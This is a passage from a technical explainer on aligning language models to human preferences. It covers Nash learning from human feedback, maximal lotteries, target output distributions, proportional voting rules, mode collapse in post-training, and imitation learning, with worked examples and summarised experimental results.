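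To keep the model near the reference policy, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

P(π ≻ π′) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β × KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

(They write τ for β and use β for something else.) With this penalty there is exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(P(y ≻ π*|x)/β)

This is the formula for RLHF's ideal policy, except that the reward is now a response's chance of beating the model's own responses, so it changes as the model does. The penalty also makes the switch from A to B more gradual. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and never gives C. In the original population, A's chance of beating the model's responses is one percentage point higher than B's, whatever mix of A and B the model gives. The equilibrium policy then gives A 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 78% of the time at β = 0.008, the value in Munos and colleagues'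 main experiments.

Nash learning and RLHF can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. In an example based on one by Munos and colleagues, a model can tell a safe joke with a reward of 0.69 or try a risky one. The risky joke works one time in three, earning 2.20, and otherwise earns 0. Its average reward is 0.73, so RLHF would favor it. But people would prefer the safe joke 50.5% of the time, so Nash learning would favor that one, because it counts a win the same however large the gap in reward. RLHF's choice makes sense only if the gaps in reward measure how much people care.

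### Training by self-play

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play. The model writes two responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the better one more likely, subject to the KL penalty.

Self-play can cycle. In the cyclic population, training shifts a model that mostly answers A toward C, which beats A. Once the model mostly answers C, training shifts it toward B, which beats C, and then back to A, which beats B. A traditional solution is to train against a mixture of all past versions of the model, but storing and running many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory and compute.

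Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent between the current model and the reference policy. The opponent's probability for each response is proportional to

π(y|x)^(1−w) × π_ref(y|x)^w

where w is the weight on the reference policy. They prove that, for suitable step sizes and weights, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, however, this bound is 12.5, which is too loose to show that the model is close to the equilibrium. The version for language models also approximates the algorithm, for example by mixing the two policies one token at a time.

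Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study self-play for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. They prove that, under certain conditions on the network, self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough, but their analysis suggests that it may be unstable with a weaker penalty. Their remedy, Nash Prox, also keeps the model close to a slowly updated average of its own recent versions. They prove that an idealized form of this method converges without requiring a minimum penalty strength.

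Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model was slightly more accurate on new comparisons, at 78% against 76%. They then trained several policies from the same reference policy for 10,000 steps each. To compare two policies, a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries, which gives a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

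| Weight on the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (the reference policy itself) | 14.8% |

The policy trained only against the reference policy beat it 94% of the time but did badly against everything else. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited flaws in the preference model that showed up against that one opponent. Mixing in a little of the reference policy seems to help, but the results rise and fall between neighboring weights, so the 59.8% may be partly luck. RLHF was a strong baseline, with a 99% win rate against the reference policy. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show how the method works in practice, not that it is better than RLHF, since the two approaches rely on different learned models.

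### Nash learning as a voting rule

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning without a KL penalty gives a maximal lottery. This is because if a share P of people prefer one response to another, the margin between them is 2P − 1, so the policy with the best worst-case win rate also has the best worst-case margin. Indifferent people don't affect this result as long as they choose at random.

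The connection matters because economists have studied maximal lotteries since the 1960s. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that, among rules that may randomize, only maximal lotteries satisfy a version of the conditions that Kenneth Arrow showed no ordinary voting rule can satisfy together. Under maximal lotteries, adding a near-copy of a response also leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged. If the cyclic population judged four wordings of B instead of one, the four would share B's 20%, while A would keep its 50% and C its 30%.

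Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these properties by training Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to name a favorite color. Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated comparisons. One simulated our original population with a 60–40 split, in which 60% preferred blue to red and red to green, and 40% preferred red to green and green to blue. After RLHF, the model answered red almost every time, whereas after training with a self-play method it answered blue, the majority's favorite. When the researchers removed green, the RLHF model's answer changed to blue and the self-play model's answer stayed the same. For a cycle among three equal groups, the self-play model gave each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, which had no more support than the others. These results match the theory closely, but choosing among three answers is a much easier case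 than writing paragraphs.

Without a KL penalty, Nash learning also has the welfare guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for maximal lotteries. This guarantee limits the worst-case loss, but the lottery can still miss the response that does the most good. Even if the 51 people barely mind getting B and the other 49 get nothing from A, the lottery always picks A.

### Why games don't reproduce population shares

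The payoff in the game can be any function Ψ(t) of the share t of people who prefer a response, rather than the share itself. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out which choices of Ψ keep the good properties of Nash learning.

One such property concerns the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. When there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the cyclic population, it contains A, B and C, but it would exclude a fourth response that everyone ranked last. A method is Smith consistent if it never gives a response from outside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties and Ψ is continuous at one half, the game is Smith consistent exactly when

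Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2

Many payoffs preserve Smith consistency, so a preference model can get the size of a majority wrong as long as it gets the winner right. But its estimates for "y beats y′" and "y′ beats y" must add up to 1, and Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee this. Developers can fix this by running the model on both orders and averaging.

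The payoff does affect how often each response appears. For the cyclic population, A, B and C appear 50%, 20% and 30% of the time under the ordinary payoff. Using the logarithm of the odds, log(t/(1 − t)), changes the shares to about 52%, 19% and 29%. A payoff that counts only which response wins each vote gives each a third. All three payoffs are Smith consistent, so someone who wants particular shares needs another criterion to choose between them.

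Some researchers want a model to give each response in proportion to its share of the implicit preference distribution, which they call preference matching. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, it should appear 51% of the time. No game that always picks the Condorcet winner can do this, because it would give that response 100% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which the payoff for a response against itself is constant, and the payoff for one response against another is a smooth function of the ratio of their desired shares. No such payoff makes the desired distribution the unique solution for every possible set of shares, even in games that don't always pick the Condorcet winner. Making the payoff depend on the ratio is a natural restriction because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between two responses reveals only that ratio.

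The proof does not apply if the payoff can depend on n, the number of possible responses. A game can then match the shares. One payoff that works is n − 1 when both players give the same response and −p′/p when they give different ones, where p is the desired share of the player's response and p′ is that of the opponent's. But for a language model n is enormous and unknown, so a developer who wants population shares is better off using methods that target them directly.

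### Whether to prepare for the worst opponent

A maximal lottery is a cautious choice because no competitor can win more than 50% of comparisons against it. But the people who use a chatbot aren't usually trying to find a response that beats it. If the chatbot's only competitor always answers B, a model that always answers A wins 65% of comparisons in the cyclic population, while the lottery wins 50%.

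Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that this standard may be too pessimistic. They propose to improve responses one step at a time instead. Given a current response y, the model draws a new response y′ with probability proportional to

π_ref(y′) × exp(U(y, y′))

where U(y, y′) is larger the more people prefer y′ to y. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The target is the distribution that the chain settles into.

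How quickly it settles depends on how far U is from a sum of two functions, one for each response. Let d be the largest remaining error in the best such approximation. Koriyama and Liang prove that each step multiplies the distance to the final distribution by at most the smaller of d and 1 − exp(−2d). If U is simply a difference between two scores, d is zero and the first step lands exactly on RLHF's ideal policy. For the cyclic population, with the log-odds of the votes as U and a reference policy that gives every response equally often, d is about 0.71, so each step removes at least 29% of the remaining distance. The three approaches then give these shares, with β at 1:

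| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, with the average log-odds as the reward | 35.3% | 38.6% | 26.1% |
| Markov chain | 36.7% | 35.5% | 27.8% |
| Nash learning, with the log-odds as the payoff | 37.8% | 35.7% | 26.5% |

RLHF favors B, while the Markov chain and Nash learning favor A and nearly agree with each other. Koriyama and Liang prove that, in general, when d is small, these two methods differ from RLHF by the same amount, up to much smaller terms, and that two steps capture most of that difference. In their simulation with 20 possible responses, the two methods almost coincided. So pessimism makes little difference when cycles are weak or the KL penalty is strong. It matters more when the penalty is very weak. In the cyclic population, the chain then approaches a third for each response, while Nash learning approaches 52%, 19% and 29%.

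The chain can also help a user who keeps asking for another answer. In an example that Koriyama and Liang discuss, three people's rankings form a cycle, and one of them keeps asking until she gets her favorite of the three responses. She needs three responses on average if the model draws from the Nash distribution each time, and two on average if it always moves to the response that most people prefer to the current one. But she would also need two on average if the model never repeated a response, so the example gives little evidence of how much the preferences themselves help.

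### Preference scores with several dimensions

A preference model that reads two responses together must run again for every pair. With eight responses, that means 28 pairs, or 56 runs if it checks both orders. A general preference model needs only one run per response. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, explain that it represents each response as a set of points in k separate planes. In each plane, it scores response i against response j as

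(second coordinate of i × first coordinate of j) − (first coordinate of i × second coordinate of j)

It multiplies each plane's score by a positive weight that depends on the prompt, adds up the results, and applies the logistic function to the total to get a probability. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the total, so the probabilities for the two orders always add up to 1.

One plane is enough to represent a cycle of preferences. If three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each scores 0.87 against the next, including the last against the first. With a weight of 0.8, each beats the next 67% of the time, the same rate that three equal groups with cyclic rankings would produce.

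Umer and colleagues use three planes, which on their data roughly correspond to helpfulness against wordiness, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the method calculates how well each does against the other seven in each plane. It then rescales the results so that no plane dominates just because its numbers are larger. If differences between responses start to concentrate in one plane, the method reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty, because the concentration may be a sign that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the preference model.

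They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and adjusts the win rate for length because judges tend to favor longer answers. The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter preference and reward models. The new method modifies GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SPPO and GPO are older methods that alternate between collecting responses and training on them.

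| Training method | With a Bradley-Terry reward model | With a general preference model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| GRPO, or the new method | 41.9% | 56.5% |

The new method did much better than GRPO, with answers 15% shorter. But the general preference model lowered the adjusted win rate under both older methods, and under GPO it made answers 65% longer. Representing cycles therefore can't explain the gain by itself. The improvement seems to depend on keeping the planes separate during training. Doing so also rescales the planes, which changes how much each one counts, so training no longer targets the equilibrium of the original comparisons.

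## Preferred-output distributions

A maximal lottery derives each response's probability from which responses beat which. A developer may instead want the model to match a particular distribution. Researchers describe at least three kinds of target distribution, and these lead to different models for our original population, where 51 people rank A first and 49 rank B first.

### Three distributions from the same votes

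An implicit preference distribution describes one person's choices between pairs, and uses her inconsistency to infer how strongly she favors each option. It fits our 100 people poorly, because each of them always makes the same choice between any two options. For someone who always picks A, the distribution would have to give A all the probability, so it couldn't show that she also prefers B to C.

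The ideal policy in RLHF is a different distribution, the reference policy reweighted by a reward. Using it as a target assumes that the reference policy's probabilities should influence the result, and that β correctly sets how much reward is needed to outweigh them.

A distribution of population shares gives each response the share of people who like it best. It weights everyone equally and doesn't reflect their second choices or how strong their preferences are.

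| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference policy updated by the fitted rewards, β = 1 | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| The same, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Shares of first choices | 51% | 49% | 0% |

The top row is also the implicit preference distribution of a hypothetical person whose choices match all the votes as closely as possible. This person would be an odd representative of the group, because C gets 13% although all 100 people prefer B to C, and A gets half as much as B although more people rank A first.

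### The target behind the KL penalty

RLHF seems to maximize a reward while paying a penalty for moving. Korbak and colleagues show that it can equally be described as approaching a fixed distribution. For a single prompt, the quantity that training maximizes is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Let π* be the reference policy updated by the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

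where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

If we put this into the first formula, the reference policy cancels:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing J means minimizing the KL divergence from π to π*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies match, so the best policy is π* itself. In our population, with β at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the first term is 0.15. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of 0.54 from π*, so it scores −0.39, which is worse than the −0.03 scored by picking a response at random.

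Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. Suppose the reference policy answers a question with a joke 60% of the time and a plain sentence 40% of the time. The joke has a 30% chance of being inoffensive and the sentence a 90% chance. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β is 1, the joke's weight is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the sentence's is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so π* gives the joke one time in three. This matches the Bayesian probability that an answer from the reference policy is the joke, given that it is inoffensive.

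A strict rule can also define a distribution of preferred outputs. To stop a model from cursing, a developer can give every text with a curse word zero probability and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. The developer can sample from this distribution without reinforcement learning by discarding any text that contains a curse word and trying again.

This view distinguishes choosing the wrong target from choosing the right one and failing to reach it. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF works because it moves the model toward a target distribution, not because it pursues reward. Pursuing reward alone ruins a model's variety and fluency, while methods that approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF. But they concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β. In our example, changing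 β alone moved B from 58% to 99.9%.

A distribution can also express goals that no reward on individual texts can, such as having half of all texts mention women. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) therefore treats RLHF as a special case of matching a distribution.

### Recovering a distribution from choices

Dumoulin and colleagues describe reward learning as density estimation, or estimating a probability distribution from data. They prove that if a person's choices follow the Luce rule and the data can include every pair of responses, the best-fitting rewards satisfy exp(r(y)) ∝ p*(y), where p* is the person's implicit preference distribution. In a simulation, they used an artificial judge that preferred points in two regions of a line from −10 to 10. After 32,768 comparisons of random points, the reward model reproduced both regions.

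A developer could use p* directly as the policy. DPO doesn't do this. For a person who follows the Luce rule, its ideal result is a product:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p*(y)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference policy outputs Luna 90% of the time and Miso 10%, and the person picks Miso two times in three. The trained model outputs Miso 18% of the time at β = 1 and 64% at β = 0.25. It matches the person's distribution only when β is about 0.24, a value a developer would choose only by luck.

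But the same DPO training recovers her distribution exactly if we interpret her choices as judgments only of how much each response improves on what the reference policy would write. Both interpretations can predict identical choices, so the data can't show which is correct.

The amount of noise in her choices causes a similar problem. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) points out that recovering the distribution exactly requires knowing both the type and the level of noise. If her choices are twice as noisy as the Luce rule assumes and she picks Miso two times in three, Miso has 80% of the probability instead of 67%.

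Counting the winners of comparisons doesn't recover the distribution either. Suppose someone's distribution over three names is 80%, 15% and 5%, and she compares every pair equally often. The names then make up 59%, 30% and 10% of the winners, because even the least preferred name wins sometimes and the most preferred can win only the comparisons it appears in. A model that imitated the winners would produce more varied outputs than her distribution would. Mikkola and colleagues derive a correction for this, but the correction depends on the noise level.

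Length also matters for text. Every added token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so any particular long sentence is improbable, even for a model that writes only long ones. Dumoulin and colleagues built a simulated judge from a model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the Luce rule, the judge preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time, although the model would hardly ever write a short one. Adjusting each probability for length cut that figure to 5%. How often a person wants to see an output can therefore be very different from how often they would choose it in a comparison.

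### Lukewarm coffee

All of this assumes a single judge. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people who rate coffees served at random temperatures, one who loves iced coffee and one who loves hot. For each comparison, the researchers pick one of the two people at random and don't record which.

If a model is fitted to the choices of a hot-coffee drinker and an iced-coffee drinker as if they came from one person, it learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys. The hot-coffee drinker tends to pick lukewarm over iced, and the iced-coffee drinker tends to pick it over hot. Lukewarm coffee also beats temperatures too extreme for either of them, so it wins often enough to look like a favorite.

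Mixing two people's votes produces different data from recording the votes of one person with mixed tastes. A single person who liked both iced and hot coffee would reject the lukewarm cup in both comparisons.

Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the test with language models. They trained one model on sentences of up to 20 tokens, another on sentences of 30 to 50, and a third on all lengths below 50. The third model generated 32,768 sentence pairs. In one dataset, either the short-sentence or the long-sentence model, picked at random for each pair, acted as the judge. In the other, a single simulated judge preferred both short and long sentences to medium ones.

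After training on the single judge's choices, the model wrote mostly short and long sentences, as it should. After training on the mixed choices, it wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either of the judging models did. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

### Learning a target model from comparisons

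*Beyond RLHF* (2025) takes the idea of a target distribution as its starting point. It assumes that there is an ideal language model π* and that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

P(a preferred to b) = π*(a)^γ / [π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ]

The number γ sets how strongly a difference in probability affects people's choices. If people pick Miso over Luna two times in three, the ideal model outputs Miso 67% of the time when γ is 1, 80% when γ is 0.5, and 99.9% when γ is 0.1. Low values make sense for language models, where one response can easily be a million times as probable as another without people always choosing it. The comparisons don't determine γ, so the developer has to supply it, and how varied the ideal model's outputs are depends on the value chosen.

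From this assumption, *Beyond RLHF* derives three training objectives:

- Preference maximum likelihood makes the observed choices as probable as possible when the policy's own probabilities predict them. It resembles DPO but has a separate KL penalty.
- Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the policy to predict the same chance of winning as the reward model for each pair. This replaces each yes-or-no vote with a percentage.
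- Reverse KL minimization also fits a reward model, then uses reinforcement learning to maximize the average reward plus γ times the policy's entropy, minus the usual KL penalty.

The entropy term is a correction to RLHF. Without it, more data creates a dilemma. If β stays fixed, the policy never reaches the ideal model because the reference policy keeps pulling it back. If β shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the policy puts everything on its best-scoring response. With the entropy term, the best policy is

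π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−α) × π*(y)^α, where α = γ/(β + γ)

As β shrinks, α approaches 1 and the policy approaches π*. In the example with γ = 1, Miso's share rises toward 67%, whereas under plain RLHF it rises toward 100%.

*Beyond RLHF* proves that for all three objectives the KL divergence from the ideal model to the learned one is at most proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that training can produce the ideal model, that the compared responses cover what the ideal model would write, and that there is no KL penalty. The constant in the bound can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. The bound is smallest for reverse KL minimization if reward models are simpler to learn than policies, which may help explain why RLHF often does better than DPO.

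The three methods did slightly better than the methods most similar to them at summarizing Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a summary by a model with 6.9 billion parameters to one written by a person. REBEL is an existing method that trains a policy to reproduce differences in reward.

| Existing method | Win rate | New method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.6% | Preference maximum likelihood | 59.0% |
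| REBEL | 82.5% | Preference distillation | 83.9% |
| RLHF | 82.0% | Reverse KL minimization | 84.0% |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with preference maximum likelihood had a length-adjusted win rate of 53.2%, compared with 44.7% for DPO. These win rates show that the models write good responses, but not that their probabilities match an ideal distribution, since a model with no variety at all can have a high win rate. The evidence for a match comes from a toy problem with a known target distribution. As the amount of data grew, the corrected method's error fell toward zero, while RLHF's leveled off even with the best β for each amount of data.

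### Matching the shares of a population

Some researchers want a model's responses to reflect how opinions vary in a population, a goal that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls distributional pluralism. Surveys can supply the target. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses one model to generate personas and their perspectives, which help another model estimate how people in a given country would answer a survey question. The method required no training on survey results and reduced the distance between the estimated and real answers by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method. But according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), there have been few attempts to make a model's outputs match a distribution of human values, although many papers measure the gap between them.

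Developers usually have pairwise comparisons instead of surveys, and these don't determine people's first choices. If half of a population ranks A first, B second and C third, and the other half ranks them in reverse, every comparison is tied and nobody ranks B first. If instead half ranks B first, A second and C third, and the other half ranks C first, A second and B third, every comparison is still tied, but half the population ranks B first and nobody ranks A first.

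*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate the share of people who rank each response first. These people vote for that response in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest vote share in any comparison. If A gets 51% against some response, at most 51% of people can like A best. The paper's rule gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit.

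In our original population, the worst results for A, B and C are 51%, 49% and 0%. These limits add up to 100%, so they must equal the true shares, and the rule gives exactly the right distribution. The rule is also exact in the cyclic population, where it gives 40%, 35% and 25%, the shares of people who rank each response first. The maximal lottery gives 50%, 20% and 30% there. When every comparison is tied, the rule gives each response a third, so in both of the tied populations above, each group's favorite appears two thirds as often as it should. Kim and colleagues prove that with three responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee more than this two thirds, and that the best possible guarantee gets weaker as responses are added.

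The rule also limits what people can gain by misreporting. Under Borda, the 51 people could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. Here, the same claim would give C a worst result of 49% and cut A's probability from 51% to 34%. In general, a group with a share w of the population can't raise its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2, and the limit is often much tighter.

No rule can both respect population shares and always pick the Condorcet winner, so Kim and colleagues add a setting to their proportional rule. It shifts probability toward responses whose worst head-to-head result is better. They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. To measure proportionality, they divided each movie's probability by its share of first choices and took the lowest ratio, so 1 would be perfect. Movies chosen by RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77% of comparisons with a randomly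 chosen movie, but both methods scored 0 for proportionality. Movies chosen by the proportional rule won 60%, and the rule scored 0.49. Turning the setting all the way up raised the win rate to 78% but lowered the proportionality score to 0.

The results were weaker with a language model. Kim and colleagues used the proportional rule to train a model with 3 billion parameters on simulated votes about ten colors. Its proportionality score was 0.09, so at least one color appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. DPO scored 0.00 but won 86% of comparisons with the original model, while the proportional rule won 62%.

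Even perfect proportionality doesn't determine who gets which response. If a model gives A to a random 51% of users and B to the rest, only about half of our 100 people get their favorite. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can give everyone their favorite with the same 51–49 split.

### Why training narrows what a model writes

Models' outputs often become less varied during training, which researchers call mode collapse. Different researchers attribute it to the reward objective, a small β, or the direction of the KL divergence. These are separate causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

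Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that maximizing average reward tends to narrow a model's responses even when several of them tie for the best. In an idealized version of training, the probabilities of outcomes i and j change according to

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose Miso and Luna each earn 1 point and Rex earns 0, and the model already says Miso slightly more often than Luna. Both names are equally far above average, but Miso's advantage counts for more because the model says it more often. Miso's lead over Luna keeps growing, though ever more slowly, for as long as Rex has any chance of appearing. If all three names earned the same reward, every a would be zero and nothing would change.

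The KL identity suggests that KL penalties change the target, whereas Sinha and colleagues describe them as merely opposing this pressure. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the best policy under the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the base policy while tilting it toward reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had in the reference policy, whatever β is.

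When rewards differ, β determines how much variety remains. A reward gap multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(gap/β). The gap of 0.71 between B and A doubles B's odds at β = 1 and multiplies them by about 1,200 at β = 0.1. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that for KL and one other common penalty, nearly all the probability goes to one strategy for solving a problem when the gap is large enough relative to β. With three initially equally likely strategies, a gap of 5.3 times β gives the best one 99% of the probability. So a KL penalty can still allow near-total collapse when β is small relative to the gap, even though it rules out complete collapse in principle.

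The direction of the KL divergence matters only if the policy can't represent its target π* exactly, because both directions are zero when the two distributions are equal. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. Imitating samples from the target minimizes the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the target's responses.

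But suppose the target is to write "black cat" half the time and "white dog" half the time, and the policy must choose its two words independently. Minimizing the forward KL gives each word a 50% chance, so the policy covers both phrases but writes "black dog" or "white cat" half the time. Minimizing the reverse KL makes it always write the same correct phrase. Lambert calls these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking.

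*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern with a simple model that chooses each token based only on the one before it. At β = 0.02, reinforcement learning made 99.6% of outputs valid, but 70% of the probability would have to move to match the target. The model with the lowest forward KL kept much more of the target's variety, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. The target itself kept the variety of valid outputs, since they all earned the same reward. The loss came from using reverse KL to fit a limited model to the target.

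Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the reverse KL for collapse in models trained to reason. Their derivation suggests that the target distribution is at least as much to blame. They note that standard training has no entropy bonus, which makes the target a single best solution. Minimizing the forward KL to that target would produce a model that is no less narrow.

### Where the variety goes in practice

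*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures how much output diversity is lost at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3, a family of open models. It compares 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, and measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. The Think version learns from long chains of reasoning, while the Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero skips the earlier stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

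| Version | Change from imitation | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, which minimizes the forward KL and should cover everything in its target. But the Think version imitated text from only two other models, so its target was already narrow. Instruct learned from more varied sources and lost less variety at that stage, but the two are hard to compare directly because Instruct's training started from the Think model. RL-Zero's stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better, because none of its rewards concerned stories, so its high score is less impressive than it looks.

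Losing variety can be an improvement if the lost responses were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring variety among correct responses alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it did not come from removing wrong responses. On programming problems, 38% remained. For stories, 16 responses from the base model contained the equivalent of about seven distinct ones, compared with fewer than three after full training, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety.

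*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models, rather than collapsing, produce output that is more varied than the text they should resemble. It also finds that further imitation training can correct either too little or too much variety.

Two other groups have changed reinforcement learning itself, building on GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often it appears among the current responses, which removes the advantage of being common. In theory, the model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 3 and 1 would appear 75% and 25% of the time. Li and colleagues set a target distribution over the responses sampled for each prompt, giving better responses more probability but none zero, and penalize the squared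 difference from it.

| Remedy and test | GRPO | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by frequency: share of valid causal graphs found | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Dividing by frequency: share of valid 3D structures found | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Dividing by frequency: share of valid logic programs found | 9.5% | 60.7% |
| Matching a group target: solution quality, text problems | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Matching a group target: solution quality, image problems | 38.4% | 43.1% |

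Dividing by frequency also helped a chemistry model find 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules instead of 5,695, with the same number of tests. But the method requires outcomes that recur often enough to count. With only four responses per group, it found 17.6% of the causal graphs, barely more than GRPO. Two long chatbot answers are almost never identical, so someone would first have to decide which answers count as the same. The method also requires rewards with a meaningful zero, because adding one point to rewards of 3 and 1 changes the shares from 75–25 to 67–33. The zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary.

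Huang and colleagues explicitly preserve several strategies during training. Another model suggests different ways to solve each training problem, and a penalty stops any one from dominating. On math, science and coding tests, this beat existing methods by up to 13.4 percentage points for one family of models and 11.5 for another. In their experiments, ordinary training improved accuracy for a while and then caused it to fall suddenly, even with a KL penalty. They attribute the fall to the model losing access to alternative strategies.

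### When one answer is right

Variety in these experiments mostly serves to find a good answer. A math problem has one correct answer, but a model that can try several routes to it is more likely to find one that works, and the user needs to see only the result. Korbak and colleagues add that even when a single best response exists, a model's full distribution can show how uncertain it is, and that its most probable response is often not its best. Variety during training or search is therefore compatible with giving everyone the same final answer.

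Population shares are a poor guide to how a model should answer factual questions, because common misconceptions would get a share of the answers too. They are also a poor guide for harmful requests, since a small share of people may want instructions for a weapon.

When people ask for stories or cat names, variety is part of what they want. An excellent story is less useful if a million users all get the same one, and a judge who compares two stories at a time will never notice the repetition.

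Contested moral and political questions are harder. A model that matched population shares would randomly defend one side to some users and the other side to the rest, so someone who asked once would not learn that the other view existed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes matching how often people hold each view from covering the range of views they hold. A single response can cover the range by explaining both sides, and every user can receive it. Matching frequencies is more clearly useful for simulating a population, for example to predict survey results.

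## Policies: imitation and direct preference optimization

The simplest way to train a policy is to copy an existing one. In imitation learning, people demonstrate good behavior, for example by writing answers or carrying out a task, and training makes the policy as likely as possible to produce that behavior. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 before they ranked any responses.

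### What copying assumes and leaves out

Imitation assumes that someone can demonstrate good conduct and that the model should do what they do. The developer doesn't need a theory of utility, of how rewards produce choices, or of how people make mistakes. Many reward functions may fit the demonstrator's behavior, but the developer doesn't have to choose between them because they all predict the same behavior.

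Asking people for demonstrations can give a different result from asking them to vote. If each of our 100 people writes the response they like best, a model that copies them perfectly gives A 51% of the time, B 49% of the time and C never.

Demonstrations usually don't record the demonstrator's reasons. Suppose the hospital's best nurse tells a caller with a mild fever to rest because she examined him that morning. If the training data contain only the call, the model learns to give the same advice to callers whom nobody has examined.

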